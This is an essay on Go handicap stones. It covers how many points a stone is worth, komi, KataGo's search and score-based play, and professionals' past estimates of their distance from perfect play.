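# Handicap stones between Go engines and professional players, and the room above human play

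## What does a handicap stone measure?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to an opposing group captures that group and removes it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A clearly weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones already on the board. These handicap stones give Go a natural unit for measuring the difference in strength between two players, which most board games lack.

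In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol. Here "engine" means a program that, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with a tree search. The best engines are so far ahead of professionals that we learn very little from an even game, so handicap stones are now used to measure the gap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, received a two-stone handicap against the open-source engine KataGo. How large that handicap is depends on what a stone is worth, which Go players can state in points.

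### Counting, and the price of the first move

Players count the score in one of two ways. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, each side gets a point for every crossing it occupies or surrounds. In a 7-by-7 example from NRICH, a website for mathematics teaching, Black has 23 of the 49 crossings and White has 26, so White leads by three points. White's total includes three crossings where black stones still stand but are cut off and cannot be saved. Territory scoring, the Japanese and Korean method, counts only the empty crossings a player surrounds, plus one point for each prisoner. In an even game, the margins under the two methods differ by at most one point, depending on whether Black has made one more move than White.

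Under area scoring, the final margin is almost always odd, because the board has an odd number of points (361) and each point that passes from one side to the other changes the margin by two. Black may win by 5, 7 or 9, but hardly ever by 6.

Black has an advantage from moving first. For centuries players offset it by swapping colours from game to game. In the 1920s Japanese organisers began to experiment with komi, points that White receives for moving second, usually with a half point added to rule out ties. Komi has gradually increased since then. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), the news archive of Japan's main professional association, dates the first increase from 4.5 to 5.5 points to the Oza tournament of 1955. The association later found that Black had still won 51.86% of about 15,000 games played with a komi of 5.5 from 1996 to 2001. Its directors voted for the next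 increase, to 6.5 points, which the Nihon Ki-in applied to all the tournaments it organises from the start of 2003.

Korea was moving to a komi of 6.5 at about the same time, but China went straight from 5.5 to 7.5 because of the odd margins. If Black's lead before komi can only be an odd number, such as 5, 7 or 9 points, then Black needs a lead of 7 to win under a komi of either 5.5 or 6.5, and moving from one to the other changes no results. A komi of 7.5 does change results, because Black then needs a lead of 9.

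The Japanese komi of 6.5 points has given nearly even results among humans. *The size of komi*, by the forum user sorin, quotes the Nihon Ki-in's count for 2018, when White won 50.48% of 4,208 official games played at 6.5 points. It was only the fourth year since the change to 6.5 points in which White won more games than Black.

Such statistics show which komi gives human players even chances. Fair komi in the strict sense is the komi at which perfect play by both sides would end in a tie. Perfect play never lowers the best final score a player can force. The two values can differ because a player who makes mistakes gains less from the first move than a perfect player would. The best evidence about the value of fair komi now comes from engines.

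### How an engine judges a position

Most of the figures in this field come from the engine KataGo. Its main author, David Wu, described the design in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020). A neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: the probability that each legal move is a good one (the policy), and an estimate of who will win (the value). The network learned both entirely from games KataGo played against itself.

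On top of the network sits a search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and at each fork it follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T ÷ (1 + m)

Here V is the average estimate of the positions examined beyond that move, P is the network's policy for it, m is the number of times the search has gone down that branch, and T is the total for all branches from the same position. The search tries moves with a high P early. As m grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on V. After a set number of these descents, the engine plays, roughly, the move it has examined most. The descents are called visits or playouts, and their number is the usual measure of how much an engine has searched.

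Earlier engines reported only a win rate, the estimated chance of winning from the current position if both sides play at about the engine's own level. Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, and the final margin. He did this to speed up learning, since a win or loss gives little information about where on the board play went wrong. The training also produced an estimate of the lead in points, called the score lead.

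An engine's estimate of fair komi can be found by varying the komi on an empty board until the win rate is even. The forum user xela did this in *KataGo stares at the empty board for a long time* (2020), with area scoring and more than three million visits each time. Black's win rate was about 43% at a komi of 7.5 and about 49% at 7. The half point matters so much because a seven-point margin for Black before komi is a tie at 7 but a loss at 7.5. In *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming*, a thread Yakago opened, another user pointed to a similar advantage for White in DeepMind's results, where White won 57.6% of a thousand games between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, two of AlphaGo's successors.

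*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes another engine, SAI, whose network outputs two parameters of a logistic curve relating Black's chance of winning to komi. A single evaluation therefore shows the komi at which that chance is 50%. The follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), reports a fair komi of 7 on the 9-by-9 board from two separate training runs, even though the two networks preferred different opening moves. The agreement is some evidence that the figure does not depend on a particular opening.

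The usual answer for fair komi on the full board is 7 points under Chinese rules and 6 or 7 under Japanese rules, which *Is 'fair' komi necessarily an integer?* (antti, 2020) considers probable. The scoring method can also shift the value by a point on small boards. On 7-by-7, the KataGo opening books put it at 9 with area scoring and 8 with Japanese scoring. These values are not proven, and Wu, commenting on antti's article, said that even 7-by-7 is beyond rigorous methods and that the largest fully solved board is 5 by 6. Antti also constructed a position in which Japan's rule on endless repetition makes 6.5 the only fair komi, and nobody can rule out that perfect play leads to something like it. Still, 7 is a good working number, supported by both engines and statistics from human games. In Yakago's thread, Bill Spight recalled an American article from about 1977 that argued for 7 based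 on 2,800 Japanese professional games.

### From stones to points

If fair komi is 7, moving first on an empty board is worth 7 points to Black. If Black passes, White gets the first move, and Black goes from 7 points ahead to 7 points behind, so Black loses 14 points by passing. One extra move at the start of the game, a full stone, is therefore worth twice fair komi. antti (2020) makes the same argument in *Table: Values of handicap stone settings*, published by the Go site Nordic Go Dojo, using a komi of 6.5, and gets 13 points.

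The handicap of "one stone" is a misnomer on this reckoning. Traditionally the weaker player just takes Black and gives no komi. But Black would have moved first anyway, so the gift is 7 points, half a full stone. With two handicap stones it is as if Black had moved, White had passed, and Black had moved again: 7 points for going first and 14 for the pass. Each further stone adds another pass. So n handicap stones are worth n minus one half full stones, or

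(n − 0.5) × 14 points

which gives 1.5 × 14 = 21 points for two stones and 2.5 × 14 = 35 for three.

Because of the missing half, handicap stones do not add up, as antti also points out. Suppose A and B are even when A gives one stone, and B and C are even when B gives one stone. If A then gives C two stones, C gets 6.5 points too many, because the two gaps of 6.5 points (in antti's figures) add up to 13, while a two-stone handicap is worth 19.5.

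Estimates that predate the engines were already close to the rule of thumb. In the forum thread *Fun with sanrensei*, Spight recalled that statistical work on Japanese professionals' handicap games in the 1970s had valued each stone at a little under 14 points, with the total rising in a surprisingly straight line up to nine stones. A participant in *How much points komi needs to be to make handicap games back* quotes Nick Wedd, who wrote in 1991 that an early move was worth just over 15 points. A reader of antti's table remembered a 1969 textbook by Haruyama and Nagahara that valued nine stones at about 140 points, compared with 119 by the formula.

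Anyone can check the formula with KataGo, and several people did. The table below compares the formula with three sets of readings. The first set comes from the forum user gennan in *Fun with sanrensei*, and the second and third are antti's, from May 2020.

| Handicap stones | (n − 0.5) × 14 | Score estimate at zero komi (gennan) | Score estimate at zero komi (antti) | Komi that evens the game (antti) |
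|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 28 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 42 | 30.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 49 | 55 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 63 | 59 | 59.4 | 64 |
| 6 | 77 | 70 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| 7 | 91 | 83 | 87.5 | 92 |
| 8 | 105 | 101 | 98.7 | 108 |
| 9 | 119 | 120 | 110.7 | 122.5 |

The last column is within four points of the formula in every row. The other two are not, and they differ from each other by ten points at two stones, although both come from the same engine.

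### Why the figures differ

"Ahead by 20 points" can refer to the average final score or to the komi that would make the position even. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, by Wu, who posts on the forums as lightvector, gives an example where the two differ. An engine near the end of a game can choose between a quiet move, which will certainly lose by about 4 points, and a wild one, which usually loses by far more but sometimes wins. KataGo plays mainly to win, so it picks the wild move. Over a hundred games against itself it loses by 20 points on average, although a 4-point change in komi would make the position even.

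Early versions of KataGo reported the first of these numbers, so they valued a pass on the first move at about 20 points instead of 14, which is twice fair komi. The extra 6 points were the predicted loss from risky moves the engine would play later to catch up. Yakago's thread shows the same inconsistency on an empty board. At a komi of 7.5, KataGo had White ahead by 1.2 points, which implies a fair komi of 6.3, but at zero komi it had Black ahead by 9.1. Since version 1.3, the displayed figure has been a score lead in the second sense, an estimate of the komi adjustment that would bring the win rate to 50%.

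Gennan's high values for two to four stones look like the older kind of estimate, since the same test had Black 9 points ahead on an empty board. Xela tried the direct method in the same thread. With two stones and no komi, the engine estimated that Black was 28.7 points ahead, but when xela gave White 29 points, it estimated that Black was 7 points behind. The komi that balanced the game was 22 for two stones and 37 for three.

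Antti's first readings, from a later version, erred the other way. At nine stones KataGo had White 110.7 points behind, yet with a komi of 110 it still rated White the underdog. A commenter on the table offered the likely reason, that the network had seen few games with such lopsided starts and had to extrapolate. Antti then searched for the komi that evened each game and corrected the table. Unlike the raw estimates, the two searches for an equalising komi nearly agree, giving 21.5 and 22 points for two stones and 35 and 37 for three. That method is the most trustworthy because the engine is judging a close game, which its training has prepared it to do.

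The win rate, by contrast, is nearly useless for measuring handicaps. Xela's run gave Black 96.9% with two stones, 98.8% with three and about 99% with four or five. These percentages also don't predict how often a human would win with two stones, because they assume that Black will go on to play like KataGo.

The scoring method also affects how much a stone is worth. Under area scoring, a handicap stone itself counts as a point, unless the rules compensate White for it. Under territory scoring it does not, so a full stone is worth about a point less. Gennan, who measured with Japanese rules, first found that 14 points a stone fitted best, but preferred 13 after repeating the test in May 2020. A stone's value also depends on where it is placed. In antti's corrected figures, the fourth stone, which takes the last empty corner, adds 16.5 points, and the fifth, which goes in the centre of the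 board, adds 12.5. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a separate collection of KataGo readings, similarly shows increases of 12 to 15 points a stone.

The figure people quote for Shin's match comes from the Go teacher Nate Morse, who told Frank Lantz in an interview for the blog Donkeyspace that Black's head start was worth about 18 or 18.5 points. The rule of thumb gives 21. Komi accounts for half a point of the difference, because White received 0.5 points to prevent a tie, as is common in handicap games. If we also take 13 points for a full stone, as territory scoring suggests, the handicap comes to 19.5 − 0.5 = 19, and the remaining difference is within the noise. Morse's number is also very near antti's uncorrected reading of 17.9, so it may be the score lead that KataGo displays at the start of such a game. A two-stone handicap is worth somewhere between 18 and 22 points,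 and no argument about engine strength should rest on a difference smaller than that four-point range.

### Ranks and ratings

One amateur rank is meant to equal one handicap stone. Professional ranks, which run from 1 dan to 9 dan, are much closer together. By an old Japanese convention, a professional rank was worth about a third of a stone. A professional one rank below the opponent took Black, without komi, in two games out of three, and a professional two ranks below took Black in every game. Eight steps separate 1 dan from 9 dan, so the whole range was worth a little under three stones. On that scale, a two-stone handicap, which is worth one and a half full stones, equals a difference of four or five ranks.

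Professionals no longer play each other at a handicap. They use komi whatever their ranks, and they never lose a rank once earned, so some 9 dans would be heavy underdogs against Shin. Rank is a weaker guide to strength than it once was, so interpreting a handicap game requires knowing which professional took the stones.

Players and programmers use Elo ratings for finer comparisons. The difference between two players' ratings determines the expected score. Under the formula in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. Elo measures how often one side wins, and a given rating difference doesn't convert to a fixed number of handicap stones or points on the board.

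### Three different gaps

People who ask how far human play could still improve may mean any of three gaps. Handicap games measure the gap between professionals and an engine, which depends on the engine and its number of visits. No match can measure the gap between an engine and perfect play, because there is no perfect player for KataGo to play against. The gap between professionals and perfect play is the full room above human Go, and we can only estimate it from the other two.

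Adding two handicaps directly overstates the combined gap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a perfect player would break even against the best engine if the engine took Black without komi, and that the engine would break even against a top professional who took two stones. The gaps are 7 and 21 points, for a total of 28, which the formula converts to a handicap of two and a half stones. Adding the handicaps themselves, with Black without komi counted as one stone, would give three.

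Even the sum in points rests on the assumption that a professional would lose points to a perfect player at the same rate as to an engine. A player with a large head start can give up some of it for safety, and an engine that starts 20 points down has to complicate the game instead of waiting for small errors. An evenly fought handicap match measures how many points one human loses to one opponent under those conditions, but not how many of those points were mistakes in the strict sense, moves that lowered the best score Black could still force.

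## How far from perfect play did professionals think they were before the engines?

Long before any engine could beat them, professionals estimated their distance from perfect play in handicap stones. They imagined a match against God, or the God of Go, who always finds the best move. Japanese players call such a move *kami no itte*, the hand of God. The usual estimate was that a top professional would need three stones for an even game, or four if the professional's life depended on the result.

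### Where the sayings come from

In *EZ-GO*, the American Go author and programmer Bruce Wilcox wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional had reportedly refused to bet his life against God with fewer than four stones. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a discussion on the Go wiki Sensei's Library, starts from this passage, as quoted by another user. The passage names nobody, so the four-stone remark is a third-hand report from an unknown player. "Three ranks" is also ambiguous, because three amateur ranks are three stones but three professional ranks were worth only about one. Wilcox probably meant amateur ranks, since he went straight on to mention a four-stone handicap.

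The three-stone saying also circulates on its own. In the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, after AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, hyperpape recalled an "old anecdote" in which a top professional said something like "I can play God on three stones." Another participant thought the speaker was "allegedly" Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese professional from the 1970s on, but this is not enough evidence to attribute the saying to him.

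Go players attribute similar estimates to Cho Chikun and Kobayashi Koichi, who dominated Japanese Go in the 1980s and 1990s, but they usually cite no book, interview or date. Fujisawa Hideyuki, also called Shuko, supposedly said he knew six or seven percent of Go, and this is no better documented. Even if he did say it, the percentage can't be converted into handicap stones. A player can not know most of what could happen on a Go board and still lose very few points, because most of it never comes up in his games.

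Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, a Korean player's look back at the AlphaGo match a decade later, gives a lower figure of two stones, which it says was the consensus among professionals. It attributes that answer to Lee Sedol and to Go Seigen, whom many consider the best player of the twentieth century, but supplies a reference only for Go Seigen. The essay is about professionals' pride before AlphaGo's victory, and a low estimate suits that story. Still, it names players who gave its figure, while Wilcox names none for three or four stones. Neither writer describes a survey, and professionals may well have disagreed.

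### The estimates in points

At 14 points for a full stone, the three estimates come to 21, 35 and 49 points, so the highest is more than twice the lowest.

Three and four stones may still reflect the same belief. A player who expects an even game with three stones has about a 50% chance of winning, so he would want the fourth stone, a safety margin of 14 points, if his life were at stake. "I can play God on three stones" might mean an even chance or a fairly confident win, and it is unclear from the anecdote which was meant.

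Suppose a game lasts 240 moves, of which Black plays 120. Against a perfect player, who loses no points, a professional who starts 35 points ahead can lose an average of about 0.3 points a move and break even. The allowance is under 0.2 points a move with a two-stone handicap and about 0.4 with four stones. Real losses are much less regular, since many moves lose nothing and a few lose a lot, but the professionals' estimates implied that their average move was very nearly perfect.

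The sayings also don't specify what kind of opponent God is. At the start of a three-stone game, the best score White can force is a loss by about 35 points, and several moves may preserve that score and so count as perfect play. A God who also knew human weaknesses would choose the one that a professional was most likely to answer badly. He might even play a worse move if he knew that his opponent would not find the refutation. Such a player could give more stones than one who played perfectly but ignored his opponent's weaknesses.

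Since the estimates were about perfect play, games against engines can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high. If an engine breaks even with the best professionals while giving them three stones, an estimate of two was too low, because a God who knows his opponent could do at least as well as the engine. But a professional who beats the engine with three stones has not shown that three would be enough against God, because the engine makes mistakes and a better player might be able to give four or five.

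### What professionals had to go on

Professionals knew from experience what three stones meant, since that was roughly the distance between a 9 dan and a new 1 dan. *Professional Go handicaps* describes an old schedule in which players only six or seven ranks apart played some games at three stones. Professional ranks were once about 35 points apart on a rating scale where 100 points make one amateur rank. They are now fewer than 30 points apart, so the whole professional range spans less than 2.4 amateur ranks.

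A 9 dan who said "three stones" was placing God about as far above himself as he stood above the newest professionals. A four-stone gap was wider than the whole professional scale. A veteran might have taken large handicaps as a junior and given them as a senior, and would have had a good sense of how hard it is to catch up against a competent opponent. From this he could judge what a stone was worth, but not how many stones a player nobody had ever met could give.

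The best players had the least evidence of how far they were from perfect play, because nobody gave them handicap stones any more. Go Seigen defeated all the leading players of his day in ten-game matches and forced them down to handicaps, but this measured only his lead over his rivals. Even such measurements were rare at the top, because the older etiquette was to suspend a series to spare the loser the embarrassment of a handicap, although newspaper sponsors did not always agree to this.

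A second source was the analysis of finished games, in which professionals often find a move that would have turned a loss into a win. BobMyers tried to derive the strength of a perfect player from this. Two equal professionals each win half their games. Suppose that analysis finds a winning move for the loser in half of the lost games. A player who found those moves during play would win the 50% he already wins plus half of the rest, or 75%.

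BobMyers converted the 75% into stones using the American Go Association's rating system, in which, as he understood it, a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games. That made professional analysis about one stone stronger than professional play. Another user objected that 83% was much too high. He reasoned that if taking Black without komi makes up for a difference of one rank, he should win five out of six games that way against a player of his own level, and he did not believe he could. He cited amateur results in which the player one stone stronger won about 65% of games. The next day BobMyers tried 67% for one stone and 83% for two, which put 75% at about one and a half stones. He then assumed that God's lead over professionals was three times the lead of their own analysis, which gave 4.5 stones.

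The answer depends almost entirely on that multiplier of three. BobMyers called it "relatively uncontroversial" but offered no argument for it, and a multiplier of two would have given three stones. The premise is also doubtful. Dave Sigaty, who had watched professional commentaries on Japanese television for a year and a half, replied that analysts find improvements but do not find clear wins in half of all lost games. A better move would have helped White, but a better move earlier would have helped Black, and so on back to the start of the game.

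Amateur winning percentages are also hard to apply to professionals because stronger players make fewer errors, so a lead of a given size is more likely to last. In the thread where hyperpape recalled the three-stone anecdote, he estimated that three stones at the level of top professionals amounted to more than 400 Elo points. Another participant, zermelo, imagined a player over 1,000 Elo points short of perfect play to whom God still could not give one stone. He would call that player close to perfect, although God would win almost every even game.

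Before the engines, the professionals who analyzed a game afterwards shared the players' beliefs about what a good move looked like. They could find a tactical sequence that a player had missed under time pressure, but if the whole profession misjudged a standard opening, nobody would mark the opening as a mistake. Their analysis therefore probably led professionals to underestimate how far they were from perfect play.

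### An endgame solved by proof

Late in a game, when walls of safe stones divide the board into regions that hardly affect one another, mathematicians could establish the best move without relying on anyone's judgment. *Mathematical Go* (1994), by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, treated each region as a small game with its own value and showed how to add these games together. Their method uses an adjustment called chilling, which subtracts one point from a player's score for every move that player makes. If winning a local fight changes the score by four points but takes three extra moves, its chilled value is one point.

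In *Where Is the “Thousand-Dollar Ko”?*, Berlekamp and Kim (1996) applied the method to a full-board problem composed to demonstrate it. A ko is a position in which the two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player who wants to retake must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The problem contains one conspicuous ko and over a dozen other places where a move still matters a good deal. White moves first, and there is no komi. The winner receives $1,000 but, if the margin is a single point, must pay the loser a dollar for every move played, so a player who is bound to lose has a reason to prolong the game.

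Berlekamp and Kim calculated the chilled value of each region and ranked the available moves by how much they gained. Both players should take the largest gain first, which fixed most of the order of play. The remaining choices were when to play a move that creates or removes ko threats, and how to handle the ko itself. Berlekamp and Kim settled these by comparing five lines of play. On move 7, White has to choose a move that leaves Black with fewer ko threats over a nominally larger one, which would lose White an eighth of a point in chilled value. Black starts the ko on move 12, because delaying it would lose Black three eighths. White now has enough threats to win the ko but must decline to fight it, and Black ends it on move 14. Berlekamp and Kim then checked that none of their simplifications, such as treating slightly connected neighbouring regions as independent, changed the result.

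They proved all this without a computer. They conclude, with the words "we think", that White wins one version of the problem by a point, and that adding two stones to the position makes Black win by a point. Under the rules they used, the outcome depends on a ko that is hard to foresee, rather than on the visible one, and this hidden ko begins to influence correct play soon after move 20.

The visible ko was too difficult for every entrant in a contest sponsored by the Go publisher Ishi Press. Berlekamp and Kim mention the contest without saying who entered. Go players often cite endgames of this kind as problems that professionals got wrong, but this contest is evidence of that only if some of the entrants were professionals.

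Even if they were, few points are at stake. In a position designed to be as confusing as possible, the dispute is only over who wins by one point. A professional who made ten one-point errors in every endgame would lose 10 points, less than a third of the 35 that three stones are worth. If professionals were three stones from perfect play, they must have been losing most of those points earlier in the game. At that stage, the regions are still open and affect one another, so the method cannot be used. Before the engines, the best authority on that part of the game was a strong professional's opinion.

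### Rating AlphaGo from its games

Early in 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee, professionals studied the games from its win the previous October over the European champion Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional. Go Magic reports that they judged AlphaGo to be about as strong as a professional 5 dan. Lee and others thought it would need at least two stones to have an equal chance against him. If Lee also believed that he needed only two stones against God, he thought he was at least as far above AlphaGo as God was above him. He said that losing even one of the five games would be like losing the match.

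AlphaGo kept training in the five months between the two matches, so the professionals may have been roughly right about the version that played Fan. They could not judge from those games how strong it would be by March, when it beat Lee four games to one.

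## How does an engine play a game it starts out losing?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in even games, but a program built like it would have been poor at giving him stones. AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win against an opponent of its own strength. White starts a two-stone game about 21 points behind, and its chance of beating an equal opponent from there is close to zero whatever it plays. The number of stones an engine can give therefore depends on both its general strength and how it plays from behind.

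### When every move looks lost

The logistic curve from *SAI* shows how little a good move changes the win rate of a player who is far behind. For a player who is α points ahead (a negative number when behind) and receives x bonus points, it gives

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (α + x)))

The parameter β sets how steeply the win rate changes with the score. It is high near the end of a game, when few points are still undecided. If β is, for illustration, 0.2 in the opening, White has a 1.5% chance of winning when 21 points behind, and a move that gains a point raises it to 1.8%. In an even position, the same point raises the win rate from 50% to 55%, an increase about fifteen times as large.

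A network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than 0.3 percentage points, so an engine that looks only at win rates cannot reliably tell the better move from the worse one. More search gives only limited help. Wu notes that when the average value V is the same for every move, the search divides its playouts roughly in proportion to P, the network's policy. At a win rate of 1%, the values are nearly equal, so the engine spends most of its playouts on moves that the network already favoured.

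Programs that predate these networks had the same problem. They judged a position by playing it out to the end many times, largely at random, and counting the wins. Baudiš (2011) found that they often played unreasonable moves in high-handicap games because the differences in win rate between moves were too small to distinguish from noise. This happened even when the program received the stones, and he wrote that against a strong human the extra stones were in some sense a disadvantage for the computer. When nearly every playout wins, the moves have similar win rates, just as they do when nearly every playout loses, and the program can give away its lead a few points at a time until the game is close.

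AlphaGo had a milder form of this fault. *SAI* mentions two weak moves late in one of AlphaGo's games, moves 210 and 214, as examples of a general habit. At a win rate of 99%, a move that gives up a point barely lowers the win rate, and may even raise it by removing a small risk elsewhere. The final scores of AlphaGo's even games against professionals therefore don't show how much stronger it was, because an engine that wins by half a point might have been able to win by 20.

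### Pretending that the game is close

Baudiš's remedy was dynamic komi. The program adjusts the final score of each playout before recording it as a win or a loss. If the program is playing White and is 21 points behind, a 20-point credit makes the game look close, and the program can again tell good moves from bad ones. It has to withdraw the credit as the game goes on, or it would keep counting a 19-point loss as a win. Baudiš reports in his thesis on the Go program Pachi, *MCTS with Information Sharing*, that dynamic komi made the program stronger in test games.

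Programs modelled on AlphaGo Zero could not simply adopt this method, because their networks had trained only at a komi of 7.5. SAI can use its curve to evaluate a position at any komi. During training, the program sometimes took a position from the middle of a game, changed the komi until the network rated the two sides as equal, and had the engine play on from there. These games gave the network the training it needed on many lopsided positions in which the result was still in doubt.

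SAI can average the win rate over a range of bonus points instead of using only the real komi. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the upper end of the range. With λ = 1 the range extends to the bonus that would make the game even, and with λ = 0.5 to the bonus that would bring the win rate halfway to 50%. In the example above, halfway is about 26%, which White would reach with a bonus of 15.7 points. A second parameter, μ, sets the lower end in the same way. SAI uses the same range for all the moves it is comparing, so a move that gains a point gets a visibly higher average.

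The developers tested this on the 9-by-9 board, with three strong versions of SAI playing against weaker ones. Against the weakest, which they judged stronger than strong amateurs but weaker than professionals, the strong versions won by an average of 7.5 points as White. When λ and μ were both 1, so that SAI treated every position as even, the average margin rose to about 31 points and the strong versions won almost as often as before. But against equal opponents, the same setting made them lose many games they would otherwise have won, because they took risks for points they did not need. Milder settings, used only when SAI was already ahead, prevented most of these losses.

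SAI's handicap games on this board were less impressive. When the weakest version took two stones and White received a komi of 0.5, the strong versions won only one game between them. White needed a komi of about 10.5 to make the games even. Two stones are an enormous handicap on a 9×9 board, so the result is weak evidence about the full board, but it does show that a good way of valuing points cannot by itself overcome a large head start.

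### Points as a second goal

KataGo plays to win but also receives a smaller reward for points. Wu's paper defines the two parts, called utilities, as functions of the final score x from the engine's side:

u_win = +1 for a win, −1 for a loss

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b)

Here b is the width of the board, 19 on the full board, and x₀ is the final score the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the training run in the paper and 0.4 after that. The search looks for the move with the highest expected sum of the two utilities.

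Suppose again that White is 21 points behind, so that x₀ is −21. If White gains one point and loses by 20, the score utility is

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(1 ÷ 19) = 0.013

The same point raises White's win rate by 0.3 percentage points, which adds 0.006 to the expected value of u_win, so the score counts for about twice as much as the chance of winning. In an even game, a point adds the same 0.013 through the score but about 0.1 through the win rate. KataGo therefore plays largely for points when a game is nearly lost or nearly won, and almost entirely for the win when it is close. These figures assume the point is guaranteed. In practice, KataGo averages the score utility over the range of final scores the network predicts, which makes the score's contribution somewhat smaller.

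The arctangent curve flattens as the gain grows, so it favours modest, likely gains over large gambles. For White in the example, a certain gain of five points adds 0.066 to the score utility. A one-in-four chance of gaining 20 points has the same average gain but adds only 0.052. This preference is sensible when KataGo analyses a game, and it keeps White from throwing away points when it is far behind. However, White still loses a handicap game if these gains only reduce the margin of defeat.

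Wu also included unbalanced openings in the network's training. In 5% of the training games in his paper, Black received up to three free moves on the full board, usually with komi adjusted to compensate. Both players were equally strong, so these games still didn't train the network to play White against an opponent more prone to mistakes.

### Training against a weaker side

In a later training run, around January 2020, Wu added games between unequal players. Posting as lightvector in *KataGo new run*, he described a small number of self-play games in which one side searched up to eight times as much as the other but started at a disadvantage in stones or komi. An extra network input indicated which side the network was playing and how large the difference in search was. KataGo measures this difference in doublings, called the playout doubling advantage, so eight times as much search is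 three doublings.

The stronger side learned to complicate the game, because a player who searches less makes more mistakes in a complicated position. The weaker side learned to play solidly and avoid unnecessary fights. Since the same network plays both sides, the weaker side soon learns to avoid any trick that works too well. Wu has argued that this pushes the training towards general ways of using a deeper search rather than particular traps.

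Earlier engines often began a high-handicap game by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, the crossing on the third line from both edges. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games, although it still often played the 3-3 point in even ones. lightvector guessed that the invasion settles the corner too quickly and makes the game too easy for Black.

In a real game KataGo searches as usual, without reducing its search for Black's moves, but the network evaluates White's moves as those of a stronger player and Black's as those of a weaker one. lightvector therefore did not expect the search to rely on more blunders from Black than usual. Instead, White aims for positions from which a stronger player would have good chances against a weaker one.

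KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lets users set how many doublings of search KataGo assumes it has over its opponent, from −3 to 3. By default, KataGo chooses this value from the handicap and the komi, using a setting of 0.045 per point of the opponent's lead. If that number is a cap, as its name suggests, a 21-point lead in a two-stone game allows at most 0.95 doublings, so KataGo would play as if it could search at most about twice as much as the professional.

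According to the file, the automatic adjustment greatly improves handicap strength, but no test results are given. KataGo's *Releases* for March 2020 introduced negative values for games in which KataGo receives the stones, so that it would protect its lead. The same notes described the scaling as probably far from optimal and suggested tuning the value to a specific opponent and time limit. If an organiser keeps the default, KataGo probably can't give as many stones as it could with a tuned value.

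### What KataGo does not know about people

Wu has called KataGo's training against weaker players relatively minor. He had no hard data but was fairly confident that top amateurs and professionals would do better than KataGo when giving much weaker players more than six stones, although KataGo is far stronger in an even game. In his view, it plays too "honestly" and does not account for what weaker humans find hard.

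The weaker side in KataGo's training is KataGo with less search, which lightvector still put well above strong amateur level. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he named the engine after kata, the martial-arts forms that people practise without an opponent, because in self-play its only opponent is itself. Positions that are hard for a shallow search are often hard for people too, so the training helps. But people also make mistakes for reasons that never arise in self-play.

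Unlike a shallow search, professionals remember many joseki, the studied sequences of opening moves in one part of the board, and can play a difficult one correctly without working it out. KataGo may choose a complicated corner sequence because a shallow search would go wrong there, even if the professional has already studied it with KataGo. In handicap games, the sample settings include a small preference against repeating the same joseki in every corner. This makes preparing a single joseki less useful, but KataGo has no information about which sequences an opponent has prepared.

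KataGo's standard network does not represent an opponent's fatigue. A human player can prolong and complicate the game because the opponent is tired or short of time, and can return to a kind of position that the opponent misplayed the day before. KataGo evaluates complications the same way whether the opponent is rested or exhausted. Wu has said that anyone who wanted a strong handicap engine against humans should start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online. Such an engine could probably give more stones than KataGo with the same amount of search.

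### The engine behind a stone count

A stone count applies only to one engine with particular settings, search and hardware. The sample file limits KataGo to 500 visits a move and stops it from searching during the opponent's turn. A powerful machine can search far more in a professional game, so two players who each "took two stones from KataGo" may have faced opponents of quite different strength. The time limit also affects the human, and Wu expects very fast games to favour the engine.

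Engines given the same number of visits can still differ in strength, because one may have a better network. The forum thread *KataGo v1.8.0* reports even games in which that version's better network more than made up for a much smaller search than its older opponents had. Using 800 playouts a move, it won 319 games and lost 68 against ELF, Facebook's engine, which had 16,000. Against an early network of Leela Zero, a public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, it won 88 and lost 4, although its opponent had 48,000 playouts, sixty times as many.

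Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position. In February 2020 KataGo released two that were probably stronger than the previous network at the same number of playouts, but weaker when given the same modest amount of computing time. Whether the new networks or the old one could give a professional more stones would have depended on the hardware and the time limit. The result of Shin's match in July 2026 also depended on the choice of network, hardware and settings.

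## How many stones did engines give professionals between 2016 and early 2026?

AlphaGo's public matches against professionals were all even games, so an estimate in stones has to come from the handicap games that other engines played from 2018 on, most of which were casual.

### AlphaGo's even games

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, with a komi of 7.5 and two hours for each player. It lost only the fourth of the five games. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, all five ended in resignation, so there are no final scores to measure the gap in points.

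At the end of that year, an unknown account, soon renamed Master, began beating professionals on the Go servers Tygem and Fox. According to Wikipedia, DeepMind confirmed on 4 January 2017 that the account was a new version of AlphaGo. It won all 60 of its games, including three against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. The Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. Nearly all the games were fast, with periods of 20 or 30 seconds a move.

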